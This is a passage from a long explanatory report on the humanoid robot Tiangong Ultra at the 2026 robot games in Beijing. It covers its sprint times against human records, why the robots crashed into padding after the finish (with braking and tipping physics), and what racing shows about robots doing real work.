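| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s | 11% |
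| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s | 31% |

The best human speed falls by more than a fifth between 400 and 1,500 metres, while the robot's hardly changes. In this sense, its 1,500-metre run is further beyond human ability than its sprint, although the sprint got the headlines. Hot motors and a draining battery evidently did not slow the robot much over the longer run, which took less than two and a half minutes.

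### Whether the robot broke Bolt's record

CBS News' *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100-meter sprint world record* (2026) describes the robot as beating the record itself. Euronews' *Chinese humanoid robot beats Bolt's 100-metre world record time* (2026) is more precise because it refers to the record time. Both articles were about the heat, but the same distinction applies to the final.

A world record in athletics depends on the conditions and officiating of the race as well as the time. World Athletics' *Competition Rules* provide for authorised competitions with independent officials. At major events these include a photo-finish judge, a delegate in charge of doping control and a starter who supervises the start-monitoring equipment. A 100-metre time cannot count as a record if the tailwind exceeds 2.0 metres per second. In its conditions for rankings, World Athletics also classes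 100-metre runs that are hand-timed or lack a wind reading as illegal marks.

World Athletics applies such standards strictly. Jacob Kiplimo ran a half-marathon in 56 minutes 42 seconds in Barcelona in February 2025, but the governing body rejected the record because the pace car had sheltered him from the wind, as Marathon Handbook reports. World Athletics also limits the soles of track shoes to 20 millimetres. Such rules exist so that results reflect the athlete rather than the equipment, a distinction that doesn't apply to a robot.

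Nobody outside the robotics industry ratified Tiangong Ultra's time. The World Humanoid Robot Sports Federation, which sanctions the Games, grew out of the first edition in 2025. Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* argued after the heat that the result was not a like-for-like athletics record without more information about timing, the start and how the robot was operated. Better documentation would make the 8.64-second time more trustworthy, but it could not replace Bolt's 9.58 in the list of human records because a robot is not eligible. Live Science makes the same point about all the robot results at the Games.

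Some critics also question whether the robot is humanlike enough for the comparison to mean much. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the winning machines were "barely humanoid". Their builders had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles and left off the hands, which saved weight. Walter added that the robots could only accelerate in a straight line and that, without hands, they could not run the 4 × 100-metre relay. His point about straight lines is fair for the sprint, but Tiangong Ultra also won races on an oval. His claim about the relay seems to conflict with a photo caption in the same article, which describes a Tiangong Ultra team competing in the relay final.

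There is still a reasonable case for the comparison. The distance was the same, the time included the robot's slow reaction, and the robot carried its own power and ran on two legs. The sprint is also a much closer match than the Games' high jump, in which the robot jumped from a standing position while the human record holder had a run-up. Bolt's time is a benchmark people understand, and engineers openly chose it as their target. Bolt didn't seem to mind. *Athletics-Bolt unfazed by robot’s record run, eyes Manchester derby instead* (Ewing, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in Budapest in September that the news "just made me smile".

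The achievement is reaching such speeds on legs without falling over, not the speed alone. An ordinary family car that accelerates evenly from 0 to 100 kilometres per hour in ten seconds also beats Bolt's time, covering its first 100 metres in about 8.5 seconds. Other humanoids are a better comparison for measuring progress in running on legs, including Tiangong Ultra itself, whose official time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds after the adjustment for autonomy.

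Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres faster than any human has, but it did not break Bolt's record, which still stands at 9.58 seconds. The robot appears to hold the best time for a humanoid, a category with few published limits on weight, leg length or motor power. Motor racing handles such differences by dividing cars into classes. If robot sprinting continues, its organisers will probably need something similar, because otherwise a faster time may only show that a team built longer legs.

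## Why the robot hit the wall

Tiangong Ultra ran into the padded mat behind the finish line after each of its three 100-metre races. So did many of its rivals, including other companies' robots, which had different bodies and software. The short run-off area probably made a crash unavoidable at its speed, whether or not the robot could brake.

### The crashes and fires

Tiangong Ultra crashed into the padding after the heat of 22 August, according to the Reuters analysis on AsiaOne. Notebookcheck's *Humanoid robots beat Usain Bolt’s 100m record* describes the robot stumbling and veering towards the side of the track, and the technology site tbreak reports that onlookers scrambled out of the way. Staff carried Lightning off on a stretcher after it collapsed. CBS News reported that "the robots" left on stretchers, so Tiangong Ultra may have left on one too.

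The semifinal crash did more visible damage. AP's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100-meter sprint record in 8.86 sec* (2026) describes sparks flying from the robot's waist, and Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano saw a small fire in its torso. After the final, several robots hit the barrier, including the winner. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that sparks flew from some of them and that staff sprayed the fallen machines with extinguishers. Almost all the robots left on stretchers.

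Headlines and photo captions easily give the impression that Tiangong Ultra burned every time. The reports support less than that:

| Round | Tiangong Ultra | Robots that the reports do not name |
|---|---|---|
| Heats, 22 August | Hit the mat and stumbled, no fire reported | One fell and caught fire behind the line |
| Semifinals, 25 August | Sparks from the waist, small fire in the torso | One on fire in a photograph |
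| Final, 26 August | Winner hit the barrier, no fire reported | Sparks from some robots, at least one fire |

The fire in the heats appears in Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* and in a photo caption that Dreier (2026) reproduces. The photograph from 25 August may well show Tiangong Ultra, since the date and the damage match. The burning robot in the photograph from the final is harder to identify. Even if it was a Tiangong Ultra, it could have been the runner-up, which was almost certainly the same model as the winner.

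Teams had some warning from two earlier crashes. PetaPixel's *The Most Hilarious Bloopers From the Robot Games in China* (2026) includes a video, posted two days before the Games opened, of a robot that hit a wall in training and broke at the waist. A Reuters photograph published by CBS News (2026) shows a robot that crashed just after the finish line of the April half-marathon.

### Energy and stopping distance

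A moving body's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Guo gives Tiangong Ultra's weight as 75 kilograms and its top speed as 17 metres per second, so at top speed it has about 10.8 kilojoules of kinetic energy. It would have the same energy after falling 14.7 metres, roughly the height of a five-storey building. A 90-kilogram human sprinter running at 12 metres per second has about 6.5 kilojoules.

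TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* (2026) lists constant rebalancing, the change from one kind of movement to another, and the amount of energy to get rid of as reasons why stopping is hard. The first two are more convincing, because the robot has to push hard against the ground for several seconds, through one foot at a time, without falling over. The energy is only 10.8 kilojoules, or 3 watt-hours, which would warm four kilograms of copper by about 7 °C, and the motors could absorb much of it by working as generators.

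With steady braking, the distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The robot would need 29 metres to stop from 17 metres per second if it decelerated at 5 metres per second squared. To stop in 10 metres, it would have to decelerate at 14.5 metres per second squared, about 1.5 times the acceleration due to gravity. Stopping distance depends only on speed and deceleration, so a heavier robot would need more force to stop at the same deceleration, but not more distance.

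### Grip and tipping

The first limit on braking is grip. On a level track, the friction between foot and surface sets the highest average deceleration:

grip limit = friction coefficient × 9.8 m/s²

The coefficient of friction is the largest horizontal force the track can provide, divided by the force pressing the foot onto it. With a coefficient of 1, which is plausible for clean rubber on a dry synthetic track, the robot can decelerate at no more than 9.8 metres per second squared and needs almost 15 metres to stop. Stopping in 10 metres would require 14.5 metres per second squared, so the robot would slip. A runner's time in the air doesn't change this limit, because the foot presses harder while it is down.

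Tipping is a stricter limit. The track pushes backwards on the foot, well below the robot's centre of mass, and this rotates the body forwards. If the foot is ahead of the centre of mass, the upward push from the ground rotates the body the other way. The two effects balance when:

tipping limit = 9.8 m/s² × (distance of foot ahead of centre of mass ÷ height of centre of mass)

If the centre of mass is 1 metre high and the foot is 0.4 metres ahead of it, the robot can brake at up to about 3.9 metres per second squared without tipping over. At that rate, it needs about 37 metres to stop.

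These dimensions are assumptions, because X-Humanoid has not published the real ones, but they are reasonable for a robot of this size. *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* gives the height of the Tiangong Ultra in that race as about 1.8 metres, which would put the centre of mass at 56 percent of its height. A Reuters story on ThePrint also gives Lightning's leg length as 1.05 metres, which puts its hips at about the same level.

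A robot could brake harder by crouching and putting its foot further forward. If it lowered its centre of mass to 0.8 metres and kept its foot 0.7 metres ahead, the tipping limit would rise to 8.6 metres per second squared. The table compares these cases, all starting from 17 metres per second.

| Case | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Speed left after 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, foot 0.4 m ahead | 3.9 m/s² | 37 m | 14.5 m/s |
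| Moderate braking | 5 m/s² | 29 m | 13.7 m/s |
| Crouched, foot 0.7 m ahead | 8.6 m/s² | 17 m | 10.8 m/s |
| Grip limit, coefficient of 1 | 9.8 m/s² | 15 m | 9.6 m/s |
| Full stop in 10 m | 14.5 m/s² | 10 m | 0 |

The stopping distances for the upright and crouched robot are optimistic at high speed, because the body moves towards the foot during each contact. To keep its foot an average of 0.4 metres ahead, the robot could put it down 0.6 metres ahead and lift it at 0.2. At 17 metres per second, the body covers the 0.4 metres between those positions in 0.024 seconds. At six steps per second, the leg would then have to push with about seven times the robot's weight during each contact, compared with an estimated three times during the sprint. The robot would probably have to brake gently at first and harder as it slowed.

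Air resistance, estimated earlier at about 87 newtons for this speed, would shorten the 37 metres to about 32. The limited strength of the legs probably adds more distance than air resistance removes.

### How human sprinters slow down

Human sprinters use the same technique but spread it over many steps. They stop driving forwards, straighten up or lean back slightly, and land with the foot further in front of the body. Outdoors, they can usually keep running into the bend as they slow down. A sprinter who takes 30 metres to stop from 12 metres per second decelerates at 2.4 metres per second squared. At the same rate, a robot running at 17 metres per second would need about 60 metres to stop.

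Human sprinters don't always have that much room either. At some indoor meetings, they run into padding behind the finish of the 60 metres, but they can see it coming and turn a shoulder or put out their arms. The winning robots, which Walter described as having no hands and fewer arm joints, are poorly built for bracing themselves this way.

Tiangong Ultra couldn't simply have continued into the bend at full speed. If a lap was 400 metres and the straights were as long as in 2025, the bends had a radius of about 28 metres. Following them at 17 metres per second takes a sideways acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than gravity. That would use all the grip in the example above and leave none for braking.

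### The room behind the line

The 2025 straight left at most about ten metres beyond the finish line of a 100-metre race. For 2026, Reuters reported in a story carried by the Australian broadcaster SBS that the mat was "several metres after the finish line", and Baptista describes "a short run-off area". Neither the organisers nor the news agencies have given an exact distance, so ten metres is best treated as an upper limit, assuming the track had not changed.

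A robot running at 17 metres per second and taking six steps per second covers ten metres in 0.59 seconds, or three to four steps. It would cover five metres in 0.29 seconds, or less than two steps. Even if it stayed upright and braked perfectly from the moment it crossed the line, it would hit a mat ten metres away at 14.5 metres per second, with almost three-quarters of its kinetic energy left. To stop within ten metres, it would have to cross the line at no more than 8.9 metres per second.

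The mat therefore had to do most of the braking. If it compressed by half a metre while stopping a robot from 17 metres per second, the average deceleration would be about 29 times gravity and the average force about 22,000 newtons, about ten times the estimated force on a foot during the sprint. Compressing by a full metre would halve the force, but organisers have not published the mat's thickness.

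Such an impact could easily damage the robot's waist. If the mat stopped the legs slightly before the upper body, the waist would have to stop the torso, head and arms. If those weighed 35 kilograms, that would take about 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. The impact may also have started the fire by damaging the battery or its wiring, since a battery that can supply a large current for a sprint can also release one through a short circuit. X-Humanoid has not said what caused the fire.

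### Could the robot brake at all?

Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes the robots that hit the wall as "unable to brake". Hannover Messe's *An Ode to the Stability Algorithm* (2026), a commentary from the German industrial trade fair, calls them amateurs at braking. TechRadar says researchers have made sprinting robots stop in simulation but not in reality, but doesn't name them.

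Guo partly supports this view. He told Baptista that braking is a major challenge, and he wants future versions to brake harder. Tang told Yicai Global that motion control becomes extremely difficult at very high speeds, and gave the example of a robot losing its balance in a bend. He rated today's humanoids 60 out of 100, with the other 40 points depending on stable control over long periods.

The crash at the half-marathon is also evidence of poor braking. The winner of that race averaged only about 7 metres per second, and a robot braking from that speed at 3.9 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop, which is less room than a road race normally leaves. However, the photo caption does not identify the robot or the cause of the crash, so it is weak evidence about Tiangong Ultra.

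The sprints are a poor test of braking ability, because even a robot with an excellent braking controller would have hit the mat, only more slowly than a robot with none. When Tiangong Ultra stumbled in the heat, it may have lost its balance while slowing down, or it may have hit the mat at an angle while still sprinting. Frame-by-frame measurements of its speed past the finish line could show which happened, but no one has published them.

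A robot that finishes at 5 metres per second needs only about 3 metres to stop at the same deceleration. If robots that slow also hit the mat, lack of room would be a weak explanation for their crashes. Scientific American reported that most of the 100-metre runners crashed on the opening day, but it did not report fast and slow robots separately.

### Why teams accepted the crashes

Braking could not improve a robot's result, and braking before the line would have made it worse. With ten metres of run-off and the upright posture assumed above, a robot running at 17 metres per second would have had to start braking about 27 metres before the finish to stop in front of the mat. This would have added about half a second to Tiangong Ultra's time in the final, bringing it to roughly 9.14 seconds. It would still have been well under Bolt's time, but would have finished behind at least two other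 robots.

The teams had a reason to protect their robots before the final, because a torso burned on Tuesday evening would be a serious problem for a team racing again on Wednesday. Spare robots and repair crews made that risk easier to accept, and after the final the teams had no next race to save a robot for. Gao, the Tianxiao Team engineer, described the collisions as a compromise for performance. Training a controller for speed alone also puts performance ahead of protecting the robot.

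The lack of room to stop is the best-supported explanation for the crash, because even a robot that braked well would have hit the mat. The scoring explains why the teams were willing to race on such a track and had little reason to work on braking. It is still unknown how well Tiangong Ultra can stop from top speed, and a trial on a long, clear straight would test this better than any further race in Beijing.

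Running fast and stopping safely are connected problems for a legged robot. Heavy legs are slow to swing forwards, which limits speed and makes it harder to get a foot out in front for braking. Smith (2026), in *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time*, treats the two problems as separate, which fits the way the teams worked.

### Lighter, lower or a longer track

Guo told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. A lighter body would mostly make the crash less violent. Cutting the robot's weight from 75 to 60 kilograms would reduce its energy and the force on the mat by a fifth, but the grip limit and the tipping limit would stay the same. Lighter legs would help more, because the robot could move its feet forwards faster.

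How hard the robot can brake depends largely on its posture. In the example above, crouching and reaching forwards shortened the stop from 37 metres to 17. Baptista's article does not explain what Guo meant by a safer posture. Guo may have meant one that helps the robot brake, or one that reduces damage when it hits the mat, such as tucking in its arms or turning so that its waist bends less.

None of these changes would let a robot running at 17 metres per second stop within ten metres on a surface with a friction coefficient of 1. The organisers could solve more of the problem than Guo's engineers by giving the robots 40 to 60 metres of clear track to stop in. Indoors, they could shorten the race to 60 metres, which would leave about 50 metres of the 2025 straight for starting and stopping. They could also count a time only if the robot stops on its feet in a marked zone. Teams would then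 have a reason to train their robots to brake, and some would probably run a little slower.

### The same failure near people

The biomechanist Matt Bundle told Reuters that a good top speed is no use if runners end up in "a heap of broken bones because we can't stop". In Beijing the damage was to robots, but the onlookers who scrambled aside during the heat were close enough to be hurt.

If a 75-kilogram robot running at 17 metres per second (61 kilometres per hour) hit a standing person of the same weight and the two moved on together, the person would be thrown forwards at 8.5 metres per second. A person who falls 3.7 metres lands at the same speed. Few jobs would require a robot to run so fast, though. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the same robot has about 84 joules of kinetic energy, less than a hundredth of what it has at top speed, and can stop in about 30 centimetres.

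A robot also has to recognise that it needs to stop. The sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang told Reuters that better turns and independent decisions would impress her more than further gains in speed. She gave the example of a robot that notices an obstacle, decides not to run into it and slows down, which she said "we haven't seen" yet. At 17 metres per second, a robot that took 0.2 seconds to react would travel 3.4 metres before it began to brake. It would then need another 37 metres to stop, so it would have to spot a person from about 40 metres away.

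Hannover Messe says that safety certification under European machinery law depends on controlled stopping, the response to people nearby and defined behaviour when something fails. A conventional emergency stop cuts power to the motors, which is risky on a robot that balances on two legs because its joints go limp and it falls over while still moving. A robot that lost power at 17 metres per second would slide another 29 metres if the friction coefficient between its body and the ground were 0.5.

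## What a fast sprint shows about useful robots

X-Humanoid wants its robots to do paid work, and almost no job involves running 100 metres in a straight line. Guo argues that sprinting builds mobility a robot can use on other terrain. Critics say useful work is hard for other reasons. The Games offer a fair test of both views, because 21 of the 51 events imitated jobs and X-Humanoid entered robots in those too.

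### What racing can improve

The clearest benefit of racing is better hardware. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, told Zhang and Chen that this year's athletic gains came from joints with more power for their weight, lighter construction, and better balance and control. A robot that carries boxes needs all of these. Sprinting also exposes weak parts quickly, as X-Humanoid's engineers learned when legs and waists broke.

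The trained running programs are harder to reuse. One worked in trials but failed on the competition track on the morning of the final, so these programs will probably need a lot more training before they can handle gravel or stairs.

Tiangong Ultra's other wins support the claim about hardware and balance. In the 1,500 metres, the first six robots all beat the human record of 3 minutes 26 seconds, according to Beijing News. If the winner took six steps per second, as Tiangong Ultra did in its 100-metre heat, it took about 850 steps. If each step is an independent risk, a robot must fail on fewer than one step in 8,000 to have a 90 percent chance of finishing the race. In the 400-metre final, the three Lightning robots, run by different teams, finished within 0.63 seconds of each other, which also suggests that these machines are consistent.

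The standing high jump is a better test of peak power. Tianzhuo Team raised the mark from 2.88 to 3.40 metres on 25 August, according to Zhang, Tao and Sun (2026), in *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on*. Suppose a 75-kilogram robot pushes off over half a metre and raises its centre of mass from 1 metre at take-off to 3.4 metres. It has to leave the ground at 6.9 metres per second, and its motors have to deliver an average of about 15 kilowatts for 0.15 seconds. (The long jump is less clear. Zhang and colleagues give the best standing jump as 4.83 metres, while the Beijing government had reported more than 7.)

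All of these events took place on flat indoor surfaces, so they provide little evidence of how the robots handle other terrain. The direct evidence is an internal test this year, reported by Baptista, in which Tiangong Omni, the smaller runner, climbed from the first to the 17th floor of X-Humanoid's headquarters. Omni also won the small-group 400 metres in 45.66 seconds, including a penalty, so one model can both run fast and climb stairs. This is some evidence, but stairs in one building are nearly identical, and Baptista does not say how long the climb took, whether the robot fell or whether anyone was steering it. The main thing missing is a comparison with a robot that never trained for racing, which is needed to test Guo's claim.

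The 400-metre obstacle race is a harder test of mobility. Tianjiao Team, which used an X-Humanoid robot, won it in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, an average of 1.6 metres per second. The flat 400 metres took 38.15 seconds, so the obstacles made the distance take 6.6 times as long, even though the rules did not require autonomy. People would slow down a lot too if they had to climb boxes and crawl under nets. Still, X-Humanoid's robots took first and third place, so the company that led the sprint was also good at crossing rough ground. This is better support for Guo than the climb. (Zhang and colleagues give the same 4:11.44 as the winning time in the 4 × 100-metre relay. Zhang and Chen had published it for the obstacle race the day before the relay final, so it probably belongs there.)

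### What the sprint leaves out

A sprinting robot needs little perception. Han Gang told Beijing News that Tiangong Ultra followed the painted lines in 2025 but now locates itself on a map and can hold its lane without looking at the lines. This works well on a track because the track does not change during the race. For the obstacle races, the robot maker AgiBot added vision to the movement controller of its X2 robot, and the X2 won the 100-metre event, according to 机器之心's *智元把“上班用”的机器人拉去比赛，拿了双榜第一* (2026), a favourable article about the company.

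| Ability | In the 100 metres | Where the Games tested it more fully |
|---|---|---|
| Motor power and strength | Close to the limit | High jump, weightlifting |
| Balance | At high speed, on a flat surface | Obstacle races, tug-of-war |
| Perception | Position in a known lane | Table tennis, firefighting |
| Decisions | Almost none after the start | Football, household tasks |
| Handling objects | None | Restaurant, hotel and dexterous-hand events |
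| Recovery from mistakes | Small stumbles only | Obstacle races, household tasks |
| Reliability over time | Under nine seconds | Work tasks of up to 30 minutes |

The sprint does not test stopping either. An X-Humanoid developer told Yicai that in training the team can slow its robots down and keep them standing, but gave no speed or distance.

The longest work tasks at the Games lasted 30 minutes, far less than an eight-hour shift. The best public evidence of Tiangong Ultra's endurance is still its 75-minute half-marathon in April.

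### The objections of Hurst, Brooks and Milford

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that true progress will show in warehouses and factories, where humanoids work autonomously for hours and produce real economic value. Liu similarly said that a robot that runs 100 metres in under ten seconds may not work reliably in a factory for eight hours.

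The best reply is that Hurst's measure comes too late for engineers, who need to know whether motors and balance are improving years before a factory can use the robot. Races show this in public, under the same conditions for everyone. But early signs are useful only if they predict later success, and here the link looks weak. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), yet its robot finished the opening heat three seconds behind Tiangong Ultra.

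Speaking to Scientific American about the April half-marathon, Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, warned that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has a human's general competence. The warning also applies to the sprint. A robot that can run 100 metres quickly may not be able to open a door or pick up a bag, which a human sprinter can do.

Scientific American's counterexample is a humanoid that played tennis against a person and adapted to unpredictable shots. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) adds that the robot, made by the Beijing company Galbot, fell during the match, got up and kept playing. This shows that humanoids can react to a changing situation, but it doesn't refute Brooks, because Galbot had trained the robot for tennis through millions of simulated rounds. The example also concerns a different robot from Tiangong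 Ultra, made by a different company.

Michael Milford, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, told the New York Times that the robots are capable in "very specific and somewhat contrived events" and that most of the sports don't translate directly into being useful at home. Dreier also quotes Xinhua's answer that every gain in speed, stability and precision can bring robots closer to being useful. That is true of stability and precision, but much less true of speed beyond a brisk walk.

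A better answer to Milford is that the criticism covers only the sports, and the organisers also ran events much closer to real work. They surveyed people in commercial services, park inspection and emergency rescue before designing the tasks, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). They held the hotel event in a hotel and the firefighting event at a fire brigade.

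### How robots did at work

The best work results were impressive, and several winners had no human help.

| Event | Task | Reported result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Tidy up, fold clothes, do laundry | Winner scored 305 points | Autonomous |
| Restaurant | Pick up food with tongs, heat it, serve a drink | Winner took 6 min 55 s | Autonomous |
| Shop | Pick orders, restock shelves, return misplaced goods | Galbot took all three medals | Winner autonomous |
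| Power tools | Fit screws | Winner fitted 18 in 5 min | Autonomous |
| Firefighting | Identify hazards, close valves, put out a fire | 3 of 12 teams finished on the first day | Some remote control |
| Charging | Charge or unplug three vehicles in 30 min | No completion rate published | Either allowed |

The household event tested whether a robot could handle an interruption, which a sprint cannot test. Partway through the chores, a voice told the robot that a parcel had arrived. It had to stop, bring the parcel inside and then resume where it had left off, as Tao (2026) explains in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*. Galbot's robot did this by itself. Afterwards it had to repeat its skills to show that nobody had cheated, and it passed on the first of five permitted attempts, according to 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (2026).

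That article reads like company publicity, and some of its numbers are hard to match with Tao's. Tao gives a maximum of 300 points, so Galbot's 305 makes sense only if there was a bonus, perhaps for the parcel. Tao also counts 38 teams, while the article gives 16, which may be the number that reached the final. The restaurant win has better support, because Beijing Daily's *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* (2026) confirms that Galbot's team beat 15 others with its robots working autonomously, although they handled model buns and pastries, not real food.

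We can learn little about the typical robot from the winners. In firefighting, each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous items, close three valves and use an extinguisher on a real fire. Rain and changing light made this harder. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) reports that only three of the 12 teams that competed on 16 August finished, and that X-Humanoid's Tiangong team completed one task out of three. Six days later, a Tiangong Ultra beat Bolt's time. The contrast illustrates Brooks's warning, though the firefighting robot was probably a different model.

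Beijing Daily's *机器人关阀门扑明火* (2026) describes a robot that crouched beside a fire extinguisher, failed several times to grip the handle and then knocked the extinguisher over. AgiBot's solution was mechanical and had nothing to do with running. The extinguisher was too heavy for most robot grippers, so the company's engineers fitted a hook to the robot's wrist, which shifted the load to its base.

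Nobody has published what share of the work runs the robots completed autonomously. Remote control halved a team's points, but most teams still chose it, according to the 北青网 article. If those teams were trying to score as many points as possible, they must have expected their robots to earn less than half as many points alone as with an operator, before the penalty. A student competitor told Beijing Daily that more teams ran autonomously than last year. But even AgiBot's hand, which won seven of the eight dexterous-hand events, won only three of them fully autonomously.

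Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told Beijing Daily that the autonomous robots had done better in the preliminary rounds than many people expected, but that they could still go wrong when an object's material, softness or angle changed slightly. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, told Xinhua that with enough training data, success rates in controlled settings can approach 100 percent, but they can drop sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

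Small error rates add up over a full shift. A robot that picks up one object a minute makes 480 attempts in eight hours. At a 99 percent success rate, it fails about five times a shift, and someone has to be nearby to help. Stepping appears to be much more reliable than gripping, since the 1,500-metre runners seem to fail only once in 8,000 steps. A robot that gripped that reliably would work for more than 16 shifts between failures.

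The medals also suggest that running and working are separate specialities. AgiBot's robots and hands won 13 of the 21 work-related events, Galbot won three, and LinkerBot, which makes robotic hands, won the power-tool event. That leaves at most four for all other companies, including X-Humanoid and Honor, which dominated the sprint. If sprinting skill carried over easily to work, the fastest companies should have won more of these events. However, companies choose where to spend their effort, so the results don't prove that racing is useless for work.

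### X-Humanoid's working robots

For the job-like events, X-Humanoid entered TianYi 2.0 rather than Tiangong Ultra. TianYi 2.0 has wheels instead of legs and a torso that moves up and down between 130 and 165 centimetres. According to Tao, it operates for more than two hours on a charge. Wheels are stable, efficient and good enough for most floors, so this robot would not benefit from a better running gait. It does share the Huisi Kaiwu software platform with Tiangong Ultra.

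TianYi 2.0 is also the robot in the company's best-documented factory trial. It has lifted boxes weighing 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves at the Foton Cummins engine factory in Beijing. The factory told Baptista this was an early-stage exploration. Hurst's test would require figures for how many boxes the robot moves per hour, how often it drops one and how often a person steps in, but none have been published.

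Wang Haihua, X-Humanoid's deputy general manager, says in Beijing Youth Daily's *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) that a system for a measurement institute in Jiangsu checks infrared thermometers automatically and has made the work more than six times as efficient. Other projects cover sorting goods, inspecting energy sites and guiding visitors, and Wang says many are already in use. These are the company's own claims, and they don't include a count of robots or hours.

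X-Humanoid has not disclosed how many robots it has sold or deployed. Its customers include universities, research institutes and companies exploring industrial uses, which suggests that much of its business is still research. Some rivals give more detail. Galbot, for example, says its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, according to Xinhua.

### Guo's plan for the next robots

Guo compares today's humanoids to the first cars. Engineers have to make the machine controllable before they can combine a reliable body with an AI "brain" that handles complex tasks. Guo told Baptista that the immediate job is to make the body and its movement stable enough for everyday use, and that the AI will take longer.

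This order makes sense for a company whose strength is movement, but the work events suggest that the robot's body is no longer the main obstacle. Wang Xingxing says the industry's biggest bottleneck is robots' limited ability to cope with new situations. Yicai's Chinese report attributes the score of 60 out of 100 for today's humanoids to Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, not to Tang Jian. It says the missing 40 points include fine manipulation.

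Guo expects smaller humanoids to start in commercial services and light industry, while Ultra could eventually do outdoor inspection or emergency rescue. Legs have an advantage there because wheels struggle with rubble and stairs, and speed might help a robot reach an emergency sooner. But a rescue robot also has to close valves and lift extinguishers, and the machines that won the races had no hands, according to Scott Walter in Live Science.
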